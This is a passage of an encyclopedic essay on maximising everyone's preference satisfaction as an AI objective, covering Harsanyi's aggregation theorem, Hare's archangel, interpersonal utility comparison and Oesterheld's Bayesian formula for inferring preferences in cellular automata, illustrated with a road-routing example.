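# Maximising everyone's preference satisfaction as an AI objective: estimation, circularity and outside criticism

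## The objective and the three questions it raises

Maximising everyone's preference satisfaction is a proposed objective for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system with this objective estimates the preferences of everyone its actions affect, then picks the action that best satisfies those preferences overall. The proposal comes from preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that maximises total preference satisfaction across everyone affected. Economists and philosophers have argued over that theory since the middle of the twentieth century, and they already knew about many of the AI objective's problems. The AI proposal is new in having a machine estimate the preferences and then act on its own estimate.

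Suppose a regional government asks an AI system to choose between two routes for a new road. One runs along a valley, close to a street of houses. The other goes over a hill and takes longer to drive. The residents of the street want quiet, and the commuters want to get home sooner. The children at the valley school have preferences too, but few have a view on traffic, and nobody knows what they will want at thirty. Many of the people who will drive on the road or live beside it have not been born yet.

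A preference, in the sense that matters here, is a ranking of outcomes. An outcome satisfies a preference when what the person prefers comes about, whether or not the person knows or feels anything. That last clause strikes many people as odd. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defended it by pointing out that people want money, success and love in fact, and would not settle for an illusion of them, even one they could not tell from the real thing. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives the case of a guest who reads a friend's private diary while she is in the shower: the guest frustrates her preference even if she never finds out. (Harsanyi also uses "satisfaction" for a person's contentment with life as a whole. An AI that maximised contentment would have a different objective, and might do well at it by telling soothing lies.)

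An affected party is anyone whose preferences the outcome can satisfy or frustrate. This is a large class, because people don't have to notice the outcome to be affected by it. It includes the people on the street and someone two hundred miles away who wants the hill left wild but will never visit it.

### The sum, and the sum as the AI estimates it

A utility function represents one party's preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the party ranks higher. The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else the party feels. Some clear rankings cannot be represented this way. For example, no utility function captures the ranking of a parent who would not accept even the smallest added risk to a child for any saving in travel time.

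Adding scores across people requires knowing how strongly they hold their preferences, as well as how they rank the options. The usual method, devised by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, infers strength from the gambles a person accepts. The economist John Harsanyi gives an example in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. A man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. Winning must then matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5, though the sum is only two hundred times as large. The method does not fix the zero point or the unit of each person's scale, so one can multiply all of a resident's scores by ten without misdescribing her preferences.

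With these pieces the objective is a weighted sum:

W(x) = a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x)

Here x is a candidate route, n is the number of affected parties, Uᵢ(x) is the utility of x for party i, and aᵢ is the weight on that party. The right route is the one with the highest W.

By the 1950s many economists had given up on adding up people's utilities. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi's 1955 paper, starts from the fact that the Pareto school, economists who saw no scientific way to compare one person's utility with another's, had defeated the naive version of this idea. Harsanyi revived the sum with a proof. He assumed that each person's preferences meet the standard conditions of rational choice under risk, that the preferences of the person making the moral judgment meet them too, and that A is morally better than B if at least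 one person prefers A and nobody prefers B. It follows that the moral ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities with positive weights. If the formula must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal. He also gave a more intuitive argument for the same result. If you choose as if you had an equal chance of being any of the people concerned, your expected utility is the average of theirs.

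The proof does not put the residents' utilities in a common unit. Doubling a resident's weight has the same effect as doubling every number on her utility scale, so "equal weights" means nothing until all the scales share a unit. That requires interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's preference is stronger or weaker than another's. People not yet born raise a further difficulty, because the route may affect how many of them there are. If the valley route leads to 1,000 people with an average utility of 10, and the hill route opens land for housing and leads to 1,500 with an average of 8, total utility is higher with the hill route, but average utility, the measure Harsanyi preferred, is higher with the valley route.

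No AI has access to W. It has surveys, traffic counts, house prices and whatever people have written or said, and from these the estimator, the part of the system that works out what the affected parties prefer, produces its own figures. With a hat for "estimated", what the AI maximises is

Ŵ(x) = â₁Û₁(x) + â₂Û₂(x) + … + âₙÛₙ(x)

In an invented example, 100 residents would each lose 12 units if the road ran along the valley instead of over the hill, and 1,000 commuters would each gain 1. The valley route is therefore 200 units worse overall. But many residents never returned the survey, and the AI estimates the residents' loss at 8 units each. By that estimate the valley route is 200 units better, so the AI chooses it. This decision is wrong by the objective's own standard, even though the AI's arithmetic is correct.

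More generally, let E(x) be the error in the total for route x, so that Ŵ(x) = W(x) + E(x). If x* is the truly best route and x̂ the one the AI picks, then

W(x*) − W(x̂) ≤ E(x̂) − E(x*)

because the AI would not have picked x̂ unless its estimated total were at least as high. An error that raises every route's total equally therefore does no harm. Harm comes from errors that flatter one option over another, as the survey flattered the valley by 400 units. And a wide search makes such errors more dangerous: the more routes the AI compares, the likelier it is, other things equal, that the winner owes its place to a flattering mistake.

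### Whose good, and what kind

Preference utilitarianism has older and newer rivals. Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* defines classical utilitarianism as the view that judges an act by the net happiness it produces for everyone affected. This view is hedonist about what is good for people, so on the valley street the question becomes one of distress and pleasure. On objective-list views, some things, such as knowledge, friendship or health, are good for people whether or not they want them, so clean air at the school counts even if no child or parent asks for it. Preference utilitarians look to what people want. Harsanyi held this view, as did R. M. Hare, who extended equal consideration from people's interests to all their preferences, including their ideals. Singer also held it for a long time, though Tomasik reports that Singer has since moved to a form of hedonism on which only consciously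 experienced events matter.

Harsanyi's main argument was what he called preference autonomy, the principle that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. He thought hedonism rested on outdated psychology, since someone who gives a friend a present is mainly seeking the friend's pleasure and only secondarily their own. But he wanted utility to follow people's informed preferences rather than their actual ones. In his example, a man with pneumonia asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the medical facts, is for A. Using such idealised preferences, what a person would prefer if better informed and reasoning well, helps the theory avoid many silly conclusions, but also moves it some way from what people actually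 ask for.

An AI could serve its operator perfectly and still fail at the objective described here. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The system does what its operator wants but harms other people. Economists call this an externality, an effect on people who have not agreed to it and are not compensated for it. A road contractor's AI that found the cheapest land and ignored the noise would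 also create an externality.

A perfectly altruistic operator would close the gap, because serving her would serve everyone. But Korinek and Balwit warn that even she becomes a dictator if she is wrong about society's preferences. This warning applies with more force to an AI that estimates those preferences itself.

The weighted sum is also more ambitious than what Korinek and Balwit recommend. They treat it as one possible formula among several, including the maximin rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. In practice they would bind AI systems only to those rankings on which people broadly agree, because of two old results. The Marquis de Condorcet observed that majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and Kenneth Arrow proved that every non-dictatorial way of combining individual rankings runs into trouble of this general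 kind. Arrow's theorem does not refute the weighted sum, which uses strengths of preference as well as rankings. But it does show how much the sum depends on comparing those strengths between people. An AI that relies on these comparisons claims to know the best option even where people are bitterly divided.

### Can an AI make the estimate?

This objective raises three questions. Can an AI make the estimate? Is the procedure circular? Can anyone criticise the objective by a standard other than preferences?

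The obvious difficulty in estimating preferences is missing evidence, which more surveys would help with. A worse one is identifiability, or whether even plentiful evidence would single out one set of preferences. For example, a family that stays on the valley street after the road opens may not mind the noise, or may be unable to afford to move. Informed preferences are even harder to estimate, since Harsanyi himself calls them theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. People not yet born have no behaviour to observe.

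Comparing the strength of different people's preferences requires an assumption that no observation can test. Harsanyi called it the similarity postulate: after allowing for differences in taste, education and so on, we may assume that another person's basic reactions are much like our own. He compared it to the preference for simple hypotheses in science, which nobody can verify either, and noted that we make the same assumption when we take other people to be conscious. I find this persuasive as a case for making comparisons at all, since a parent with one nut left at the end of a walk has to decide which child is hungrier. It is a much weaker case for any particular rate of exchange between residents' sleep and commuters' minutes. The postulate also starts from the reactions of whoever is making the comparison. An AI may have no relevant reactions of its own, and would then have to base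 its comparisons on human judgements, which differ.

### Three loops

"Circular" can mean several things here. One trouble concerns meaning, one concerns cause and effect, and one concerns self-reference.

The estimate may define what it is supposed to measure. Suppose "what the residents prefer" means whatever an approved procedure reports. Then the error E(x) is zero for every route by definition, and a resident who complains that the AI has misread her cannot be right. Idealised preferences are prone to this problem, because often the only fact to check them against is the result of the idealising. Tomasik concedes that different ways of idealising may give significantly different answers, and that the best one can do is settle on a plausible one. That may be tolerable if there is some independent reason to care about the answer. If the only reason is that the answer reveals what people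 prefer, the reasoning is circular.

The AI's actions may also change the preferences it measures. Once the valley road is open, people who hate traffic move away and people who like a short commute move in, and twenty years later a survey finds the residents content. Even asking people about their preferences can change them, since six months of public meetings about noise will teach people to mind noise. In their introduction, Sen and Williams call the assumption that preferences exist independently of the process that serves them "abstraction". They object that a society needs institutions to find out people's true preferences, and that these institutions will themselves form and alter preferences. This feedback isn't a logical fallacy, but the formula doesn't specify whether the old preferences or the new ones are the test of a good decision, so somebody has to decide.

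The preferences counted may include people's views about the objective itself. One resident does not care where the road goes but hates the idea of deciding by adding up preferences. She wants a vote, so her satisfaction depends on how the AI decides. Another resident wants only that the government build whichever route has the highest total preference satisfaction. The AI needs the totals to score the routes for him, but it needs his scores to calculate the totals. One such resident among thousands has little effect, but if every resident were like him, there would be no independent preferences to add up.

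### Criticism from inside and from outside

An internal critique is an objection that the objective fails by its own standard. The residents who say "we mind the noise far more than you think" are making an internal critique of the estimate of their preferences. An external critique appeals to a standard other than preference satisfaction.

A complaint about the weighting can be internal or come from outside. A resident who says that the AI gives a commuter's minute too much weight against an hour of her sleep may mean that it has misjudged how strongly people feel, which is an internal complaint. Or she may mean that those who have least should count for more, however strongly anyone feels, which is an appeal to fairness. Harsanyi himself made an outside adjustment when he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, even those that survive full information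 and careful thought. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill, and that goodwill to one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another. Sen and Williams answer that no formal feature distinguishes the preferences he excludes, and that his motive is simply moral. They seem right to me. Most people will be glad to exclude the sadist's wishes, but doing so relies on a moral judgement that doesn't come from his preferences.

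Other objections concern the aim itself. Sen and Williams argue that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. For example, giving a person a fair deal may matter even if he has not asked for one. They also argue from rights, using the example of Mr A, who would rather not read a certain book and wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. The strength of that second wish gives it no extra moral weight, because what she reads is her affair. They note that respecting such rights can conflict even with the principle that what everyone prefers is better, an assumption in Harsanyi's proof that he thought hardly anybody could object to. A critic who rejects that assumption can reject the proof's conclusion without finding an error in the mathematics.

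A preference utilitarian has a reply to such critics. If a resident says that the government promised in writing never to build in the valley and must keep its promise, the AI can record that she wants the promise kept, and how strongly. Sen and Williams call this "reduction", the treatment of ideals and principles as preferences like any other. The resident will object that she was giving a reason and the AI has recorded it as a wish. Better data would not settle this disagreement, even if the estimator were the being Hare imagined, who knows everyone's preferences and makes no mistakes.

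## Hare's archangel: an estimator who knows everyone's preferences

Hare called this being the archangel and described it in *Moral Thinking* (1981). The reference site *Philosophers* quotes him as giving it "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses". The archangel needs no surveys because it knows everything about what each resident of the valley street and each commuter wants, and it favours nobody. In the notation of the road example, its estimated utilities equal the true ones, so it has no problem with missing evidence or identifiability. Hare held that such a being, reasoning only from the facts and the meaning of the word "ought", would arrive at preference utilitarianism. If he was right, an AI that maximises preference satisfaction imitates an ideal moral thinker, though with worse information, but if he was wrong, the AI may lack something more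 important than information.

### From "I ought" to a sum

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, works through the argument with an example. A lecturer is at home on a fine day when the department secretary rings to say that two students, John and Mary, are waiting for him. He would much rather cycle in than drive, but the students want him there as soon as possible. If his preference for cycling counts as +4, and theirs against it as −3 and −2, the total is −1, so a preference utilitarian tells him to take the car.

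Hare wanted the lecturer to reach the same answer by thinking through what a moral judgement is. Suppose the lecturer is tempted to say "I ought to cycle". For Hare, this is a prescription, which expresses a preference. It is also universal, so it covers every situation exactly like this one, including those in which the lecturer occupies somebody else's position. He must therefore be willing to prescribe cycling both for the case in which he is John and for the one in which he is Mary. To imagine being John, he has to imagine having John's body, character, beliefs and desires as well as John's seat in the corridor.

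The argument depends mostly on the next step. The lecturer sees that if he were John, he would oppose the cycling with strength 3. According to Hare, the lecturer cannot fully know this without now acquiring an equally strong preference about what should happen if he were John. Allan Gibbard later named this principle Conditional Reflection. Hare thought it followed from the meaning of "I". He took the word to be partly prescriptive, so that to call someone "I" is already to care specially about satisfying that person's preferences.

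The lecturer now has all three preferences himself, so he can settle the matter as he would any conflict among his own wishes. Hare's example is a motorist who wants to move a bicycle to make room for his car. If the bicycle is his and moving it is less of a nuisance than failing to park, he moves it. If it belongs to someone else who mildly objects, full knowledge of the objection gives the motorist an equally mild objection of his own, and he weighs the two preferences as before. Hare thought a conflict between people would become a conflict within one person in this way, however many people were involved.

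### Doubling the lecturer's scale

The sum makes sense only if 4, 3 and 2 are on the same scale. But each person's unit is arbitrary, so doubling all the lecturer's numbers describes him equally well. His +4 then becomes +8, the total is 8 − 3 − 2 = +3, and he ought to cycle. Any increase of more than a quarter in his numbers is enough to change the verdict.

Rabinowicz calls the common scale a highly contentious assumption and observes that Hare more or less takes it for granted. Conditional Reflection doesn't supply the scale, even though it has one person take on everyone's preferences. It requires the lecturer's new preference to have the *same* strength as John's, which has no definite meaning unless a unit of John's preference strength equals a definite amount of the lecturer's. One archangel might take on John's preference at a strength of 3 and another at 1.5, and none of John's choices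 could show that either was mistaken.

Hare could answer that the archangel reproduces John's whole state of mind, including its strength. This would work if strength is a real feature of minds that can be equal in two people. That may be true, but it is a claim about minds and does not follow from the logic of "ought".

### Preferences about situations that will never arise

Even with a common scale, Conditional Reflection is open to doubt. A person may know that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, but it hardly follows that he now wants himself to cause pain in that case. Rabinowicz concludes that the principle needs some qualification, and suggests that it may be a demand of rationality on self-confident, well-integrated people rather than a truth about the word "I". This qualification creates a problem for a preference utilitarian, because someone must then decide which preferences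 are too corrupt to take on. Hare had no list of such preferences, and he counted even a fanatic's convictions at full strength.

The argument has a gap even when everyone's preferences are as reasonable as the students'. Rabinowicz credits the philosophers Schueler and Persson with noticing that the lecturer's three preferences do not conflict. His wish to cycle concerns the real situation, while his two new preferences concern imaginary situations in which he is John or Mary. If he cycles, he satisfies the first preference without frustrating the other two, since he will never be John or Mary. The wishes of a motorist who moves his own bicycle do conflict, because both are about the same bicycle on the same afternoon.

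On Rabinowicz's reading, Hare relied on universality to close this gap. The lecturer needs one preference that covers all three situations, so he takes a preference he has about one situation, extends it to the others and sees whether it survives. With two people the stronger preference wins, which is the utilitarian answer, but with three the method can go wrong. The lecturer's +4 outweighs the −3 in John's situation and then, separately, the −2 in Mary's. The students' preferences are never combined, so he cycles. Persson proposed combining them by having the lecturer pretend not to know which of the three people he is. With a one-in-three chance of being each, the expected value of cycling is −1/3, so he drives. Hare rejected this because he wanted no make-believe in moral reasoning. The pretence would also be odd for an archangel, since it would have to ignore something it knows.

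Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg suggested that the lecturer should instead revise his own preferences. He starts with (+4, −3, −2) and needs a uniform set (x, x, x). He should choose the x that departs least from where he started, just as a careful person who revises her beliefs changes no more than she must. If he measures the departure by ordinary Euclidean distance, he minimises

(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)²

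This is smallest when 3x + 1 = 0, so x = −1/3, the average of the three numbers. That is the utilitarian answer.

This result depends on squaring the gaps. If he adds up the plain gaps instead, a measure called city-block distance, the best x is the middle value, −2, and he still drives. But if we double his scale, so that he starts with (+8, −3, −2), the average rises to +1 and he cycles on the Euclidean measure. The middle value stays at −2, and would do so even if his number were 800. With an odd number of people, none of them indifferent, the city-block measure always gives the result the majority prefers, however strongly the minority feels. Rabinowicz gives a similar case, (+6, 0, −3), where the average is +1 and the middle value is 0. Rabinowicz admits that he cannot explain why the Euclidean measure should be the one that yields utilitarianism. Squaring gives extra weight to large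 departures from any one person's preference, which looks like a concern for fairness, but a preference utilitarian does not care about fair distribution for its own sake.

The case for changing as little as possible is also weaker for preferences than for beliefs. People keep a belief because they think it is true, but a preference need not involve any claim to truth. A more serious problem is that only the lecturer's preferences change, while John and Mary still want what they wanted before. If the lecturer ends up wanting to drive because that is the simplest way to make his own preferences consistent, John learns something about the lecturer's psychology but has no obvious reason to consider the result fair to him.

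Daniel Elstein proposed a version closer to Hare's. The lecturer turns each of his three preferences into a partial "ought" that applies in all three situations, then balances these "oughts", getting −1 in each situation. Rabinowicz finds this somewhat less question-begging, but he does not know what entitles the lecturer to turn a preference into a partial "ought".

Zeno Vendler thought the gap was an illusion. He argued that to imagine being John is to imagine the one real situation from John's point of view, so the preferences do conflict. But Conditional Reflection depends on a person's concern for himself. If the lecturer is imagining the real John, self-concern gives him no reason to adopt John's preferences. If he is imagining himself in John's circumstances, he is again imagining a situation that will never arise. I think this dilemma is the derivation's most serious problem. The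 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* also doubts that posterity will endorse the theory's logic. One can still accept the sum as a moral principle, but someone who rejects it need not be misusing the word "ought".

### Harsanyi's observer and his theorem

Harsanyi had adopted the pretence of ignorance decades earlier. His impartial observer chooses as if he were equally likely to be anyone concerned. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces this observer to a few lines of a 1953 paper. The observer may know everything about the lecturer, John and Mary except which of them he will be.

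Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain what it takes to get a sum out of this. The observer must follow the standard rules for choice under risk. He must also accept each person's own ranking whenever he imagines being that person, a condition that Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance. Their example is about fruit. Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and an apple is worth *a* on her scale, where a coconut is 0 and a banana 1. Let the observer put being Ann with a banana at *b*, and being Ann with a coconut at *c*. He must then put being Ann with an apple at

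c + a(b − c)

Ann's preferences determine *a*, while the observer supplies *b* and *c*. The difference between *b* and *c* is the weight given to Ann's preferences, and two observers who understand Ann equally well can disagree about it.

Harsanyi's 1955 proof of the weighted sum, which economists now call the aggregation theorem, does not use the observer. It assumes the rules for choice under risk and respect for unanimous preferences. The proof is short in the fruit case. Bob also likes bananas most and coconuts least, and a strawberry is worth *s* to him. The moral value is set at 1 if both people get a banana and at 0 if both get a coconut. It is *p* if Ann gets the banana and Bob the coconut, and *q* if Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut.

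If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's ranking matters, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has moral value *pa*. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has value *qs*. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails brings both a coconut. In the other, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob a half chance of a strawberry, so both tosses are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good morally. If *x* is the value of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, then ½x = ½pa + ½qs, and so

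x = pa + qs

This result is impressive because the adding follows from the rules of probability and doesn't have to be assumed. But the proof requires only that *p* and *q* add up to 1. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *s* is 0.8, and only one of the two can have the fruit they like. With equal weights, Bob should get his strawberry, by 0.4 to 0.3. If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.3, Ann should get her apple, by 0.42 to 0.24. Both moral rankings satisfy every assumption of the theorem. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore describes Harsanyi's results as foundations for "weighted utilitarian" rules.

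Requiring equal weights does not settle the matter, because Ann's scale and Bob's still have no common unit. Harsanyi replied that a rational and impartial person has to act as if he had compared their utilities, just as a rational gambler has to act as if he had assigned probabilities. That seems true, and it means that an AI which chooses a road has in effect chosen weights. But it does not help the AI choose those weights, and the AI has no equivalent of the race result that gamblers can check their probabilities against.

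### What the utilities measure

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. According to Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, they argued that Harsanyi at most proved something about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, without connecting these to how well people's lives go. Suppose, following Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, that a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other none, the sum is about 3.2. The equal split has the higher sum of utilities, although total well-being is the same. Someone who maximised this sum would be a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, and would satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions just as well as a utilitarian.

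Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the dispute to measurement. The critics hold that expected utility theory only ranks options, whereas utilitarians need to know how much better one option is than another. If a resident of the valley street dislikes risk, an AI that infers strength of preference from her choices between gambles will treat her caution as evidence of how much she minds noise, and Sen would question that inference.

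The criticism badly damaged the reputation of Harsanyi's theorems. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recall that readers first acclaimed them as pathbreaking and that Sen later judged them hardly relevant to social ethics, though Mongin (1994) had already argued that at least one of Sen's major objections had an answer. Harsanyi himself seems to have missed the point, and accused Sen of being a utilitarian who went to great trouble to hide it. Greaves offers him a better defence. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" had no settled scale beyond better and worse, so Harsanyi was free to pick one, and there was no independent quantity for his numbers to misrepresent. On this view, asking whether one life improves twice as much as another is like asking whether one box is twice the size of another when "size" might mean height or volume.

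A preference utilitarian can use this defence more easily than a hedonist, because they can say that strength of preference is whatever a person's choices between gambles reveal. But Greaves applies the defence only to the scale for a single person. She accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi reached only *weighted* utilitarianism, and sets it aside, so the defence doesn't settle whether the lecturer's preference counts as 4 or as 8.

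### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi hoped to derive comparisons between people from preferences themselves. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) give the example of a restaurant where Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena can ask whether she would rather be herself, with her own tastes, eating meat, or be Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. An extended preference is a preference like this, between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Anyone who has one has compared two people's positions, and if she also ranks gambles over such positions, she has compared the sizes of their gains. Critics have doubted whether anyone can coherently prefer to be somebody else. Greaves and Lederman reply that people often prefer what they know will not happen, as a sick woman may prefer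 to be cured while knowing she will stay ill.

Extended preferences yield a single standard only if everybody shares them. Harsanyi thought that, fundamentally, everybody does. He argued that tastes have causes, so the description of a life should include the causes of the person's tastes. For example, a life of adventure would be described together with a taste for adventure and the genes and upbringing that produce it. He claimed that everyone would rank that life and a quiet life, described just as fully, the same way.

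John Broome answered with the example of Olga, who values understanding above money, and Neil, who has the opposite preference. Even a full description of the banker's life, including the upbringing that makes a person love banking, would not make Olga want it, because her own upbringing still shapes her preferences as she reads. This objection seems to me decisive, because reading about an upbringing is different from having had it.

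Someone must then combine people's differing extended preferences into one standard. Greaves and Lederman set aside the general difficulties of doing so and argue that problems arise even with the idealised preferences of informed and rational people. Olga, for example, may think so little of a banker's desires that, if she had to have them, she would rather they went unsatisfied. She would prefer being an academic who longs to be a banker to being a banker who is glad to be one. Her preferences then violate the principle of acceptance. A standard built from preferences like hers can overrule Neil about what is good for him, which a preference-satisfaction theory is meant to avoid.

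One might rule this out by requiring that a fully informed and rational person never prefer a worse position to a better one. But if such people still disagree about Olga's life and Neil's, neither life can count as better, and the two can't count as equally good. In a country of millions, one rational person who thinks education makes a life worse would be enough to stop us from judging a schooled person better off than an otherwise identical unschooled one.

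A stricter requirement, that rational people's extended preferences match the facts about who is better off, would make all rational people agree. But this theory defines those facts as whatever rational people prefer, so the estimate would define what it is supposed to measure. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 is true because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as someone with true beliefs about arithmetic.

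They still accept that some comparisons between people are possible. A donor who gives $5 towards a mosquito net, for example, plainly loses less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. They sketch two other ways to account for such facts. One counts places in each person's ranking and treats a move of one place as worth the same to everybody. If the only options are the bicycle and the car, the lecturer, who prefers the bicycle, loses to the two students by two places to one. If there is also a taxi, which he ranks between the two and the students rank above both, his preference for the bicycle over the car spans two places, while each student's opposite preference still spans one. The result is then a tie, although nobody's feelings about the bicycle or the car have changed.

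The other approach takes it as a basic fact that one person wants something more than another person does. People often talk this way, for instance about which of two children wants an extra scoop of ice cream more. These facts would give the archangel its common scale, but they would help an AI less. The AI would need a further assumption, such as Harsanyi's similarity postulate, to infer from anything it could record how strongly the lecturer wants to cycle compared with how strongly John wants him not to.

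Suppose two archangels consider the lecturer's morning. Both know every gamble that he, John and Mary would accept, and neither favours anyone. One counts the lecturer's preference as 4 and sends him to the car, while the other counts it as 8 and lets him cycle. If there are basic facts about whose preference is stronger, at least one archangel does not know everything. If there are no such facts, neither is mistaken, and they differ only over how much one person's wishes should count against another's. The resident who complains that the AI gives her sleep too little weight against a commuter's minutes would then be making a moral claim about how much she should count, because the AI would have no fact to misjudge.

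## Oesterheld's formula: inferring preferences from physical behaviour

Hare's archangel and Harsanyi's theorem both start from a list of people who have preferences. A complete physical description of the valley gives the position of every particle but does not identify the residents or their wishes. An AI working from that description would first have to decide which things in the valley have preferences.

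Caspar Oesterheld published a formula for this in the journal *Synthese* in 2016. In a lightly revised version, *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2018), Oesterheld objects that economists treat agents like the players of a board game, who sit outside the game and bring their goals with them. Real people are part of the physical world, and their goals result from processes in their bodies.

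### A world made of cells

The formula applies to a cellular automaton, a toy universe of cells that each hold one of a few values. A fixed rule computes the cells' next values from their current ones. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, the cells are squares on a grid, each on or off, and some patterns move across the grid or build other patterns.

This setting is far easier to handle than real physics. It also lacks faces and the other cues people usually rely on, so anyone who wants to count the preferences in it has to define what a preference is. A *structure* is a pattern of values on some finite set of cells at one moment. A *history* is the whole sequence of states, and a utility function assigns a number to each history.

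To work out what a structure prefers, Oesterheld imagines meeting a very odd organism. One could put it in different surroundings and watch what it brings about. If some quantity rises wherever the organism goes, the organism may be aiming to increase it. But entropy, roughly disorder, rises almost everywhere with or without the organism, so its rise is not evidence of a goal. Another problem is that one can always invent a bizarrely specific goal that fits whatever the organism did.

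### A probability for each goal

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, deals with both problems:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

Here str@i means that the structure exists at time step i, and u is a candidate utility function. The prior P(u) is the plausibility of that goal before anyone looks at the structure. To get the likelihood P(str@i | u), Oesterheld treats "this structure has goal u" as equivalent to "someone who wanted to maximise u chose this structure". The likelihood is then the probability that an approximately rational chooser with that aim would have picked this structure.

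Suppose a small pattern keeps repairing a wall around an empty patch of cells. Either its goal is to keep the patch empty, with a prior of 0.2, or it is indifferent, with a prior of 0.8. Someone who wanted the patch empty would choose this pattern with probability 0.5, and someone who didn't care would choose it with probability 0.1. The goal's probability after seeing the pattern is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

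The 0.5 would be much lower if a great many other patterns would have kept the patch empty just as well, which is how the formula handles entropy. At 0.1, the answer falls back to the prior of 0.2, and the pattern is no evidence of the goal. The prior handles bizarre goals by giving them a very low starting probability.

The welfare of the structure is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities:

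U(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) · u(h)

where h is the history. If the goal scores 9 for a history in which the patch stays empty, and indifference scores 0 for every history, the structure's welfare in that history is 0.56 × 9, or about 5. The final step adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step. The best history is the one with the highest total.

A structure doesn't have to be alive, conscious or a person to enter this sum. Oesterheld expects that, for meaningless patterns, most of the probability will fall on constant utility functions, which rate all histories equally and so don't affect decisions. He therefore doesn't need a sharp line between things that matter morally and things that don't, which nobody has managed to draw in physical terms.

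### The choices inside the formula

Whoever applies the formula chooses the prior. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the probability of the wall-builder's goal to 0.83. Oesterheld admits that such priors are ultimately subjective, though he mentions Solomonoff's, which favours goals that a short computer program can describe. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and no computer can calculate this prior exactly.

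The likelihood requires a model of rational choice, and decision theorists still disagree about what rational choice is. The scale of each utility function is as undetermined as it was for the two archangels, and doubling it raises the wall-builder's welfare from 5 to 10. Oesterheld acknowledges that he either ignores this problem or hopes that applying one procedure to all structures is fair enough. In a footnote he suggests rescaling every utility function to the range from 0 to 1, which would give a mild wish as much weight as a desperate one.

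The sum counts every finite set of cells as a separate structure, and ten cells contain 1,023 non-empty sets. Adding one irrelevant cell to the wall-builder creates a new structure that may well receive the same goal with the same probability. Oddly, an agent's weight in the total then depends on how many near-copies of it we can mark out and how many time steps it lasts.

Because the sums are infinite, they may also diverge. If one history adds 2 units of welfare at every step and another adds 1, both totals are infinite. Oesterheld proposes comparing such histories term by term, so that the first is ahead by 1 at every step. This works for simple cases, but the value of some infinite sums depends on the order of their terms. For example, 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … comes to about 0.69, while the same terms taken one positive and two negative at a time come to half that. The physics of a cellular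 automaton does not determine which order is right.

### What the estimate could get wrong

Oesterheld calls a structure's welfare its expected utility. The term normally implies an actual utility to be uncertain about, but he denies that there is one. In his view, people only imagine a real welfare function that Bayes' theorem could uncover, and "the structure itself is all there exists".

No later event can confirm or refute the 0.56 for the wall-builder, whereas one can check a forecaster's probabilities of rain against the weather over many days. The 0.56 works less as a measure of doubt than as the share of the structure's welfare that depends on the empty patch.

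An AI can still make errors if it sees only part of a structure or uses a poor approximation, because its figure will then differ from the one the formula yields for the complete physical facts. In the road example, that difference would be the error E(x). But the formula's own result defines the preferences it is supposed to measure, so a resident who protests that it misjudges her only adds another physical fact, which the formula has already taken into account.

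Oesterheld concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that people might then revise or discard the formula. That willingness seems right, but it means they would be judging the formula by an independent idea of what preferences are.

### Where the preferences are

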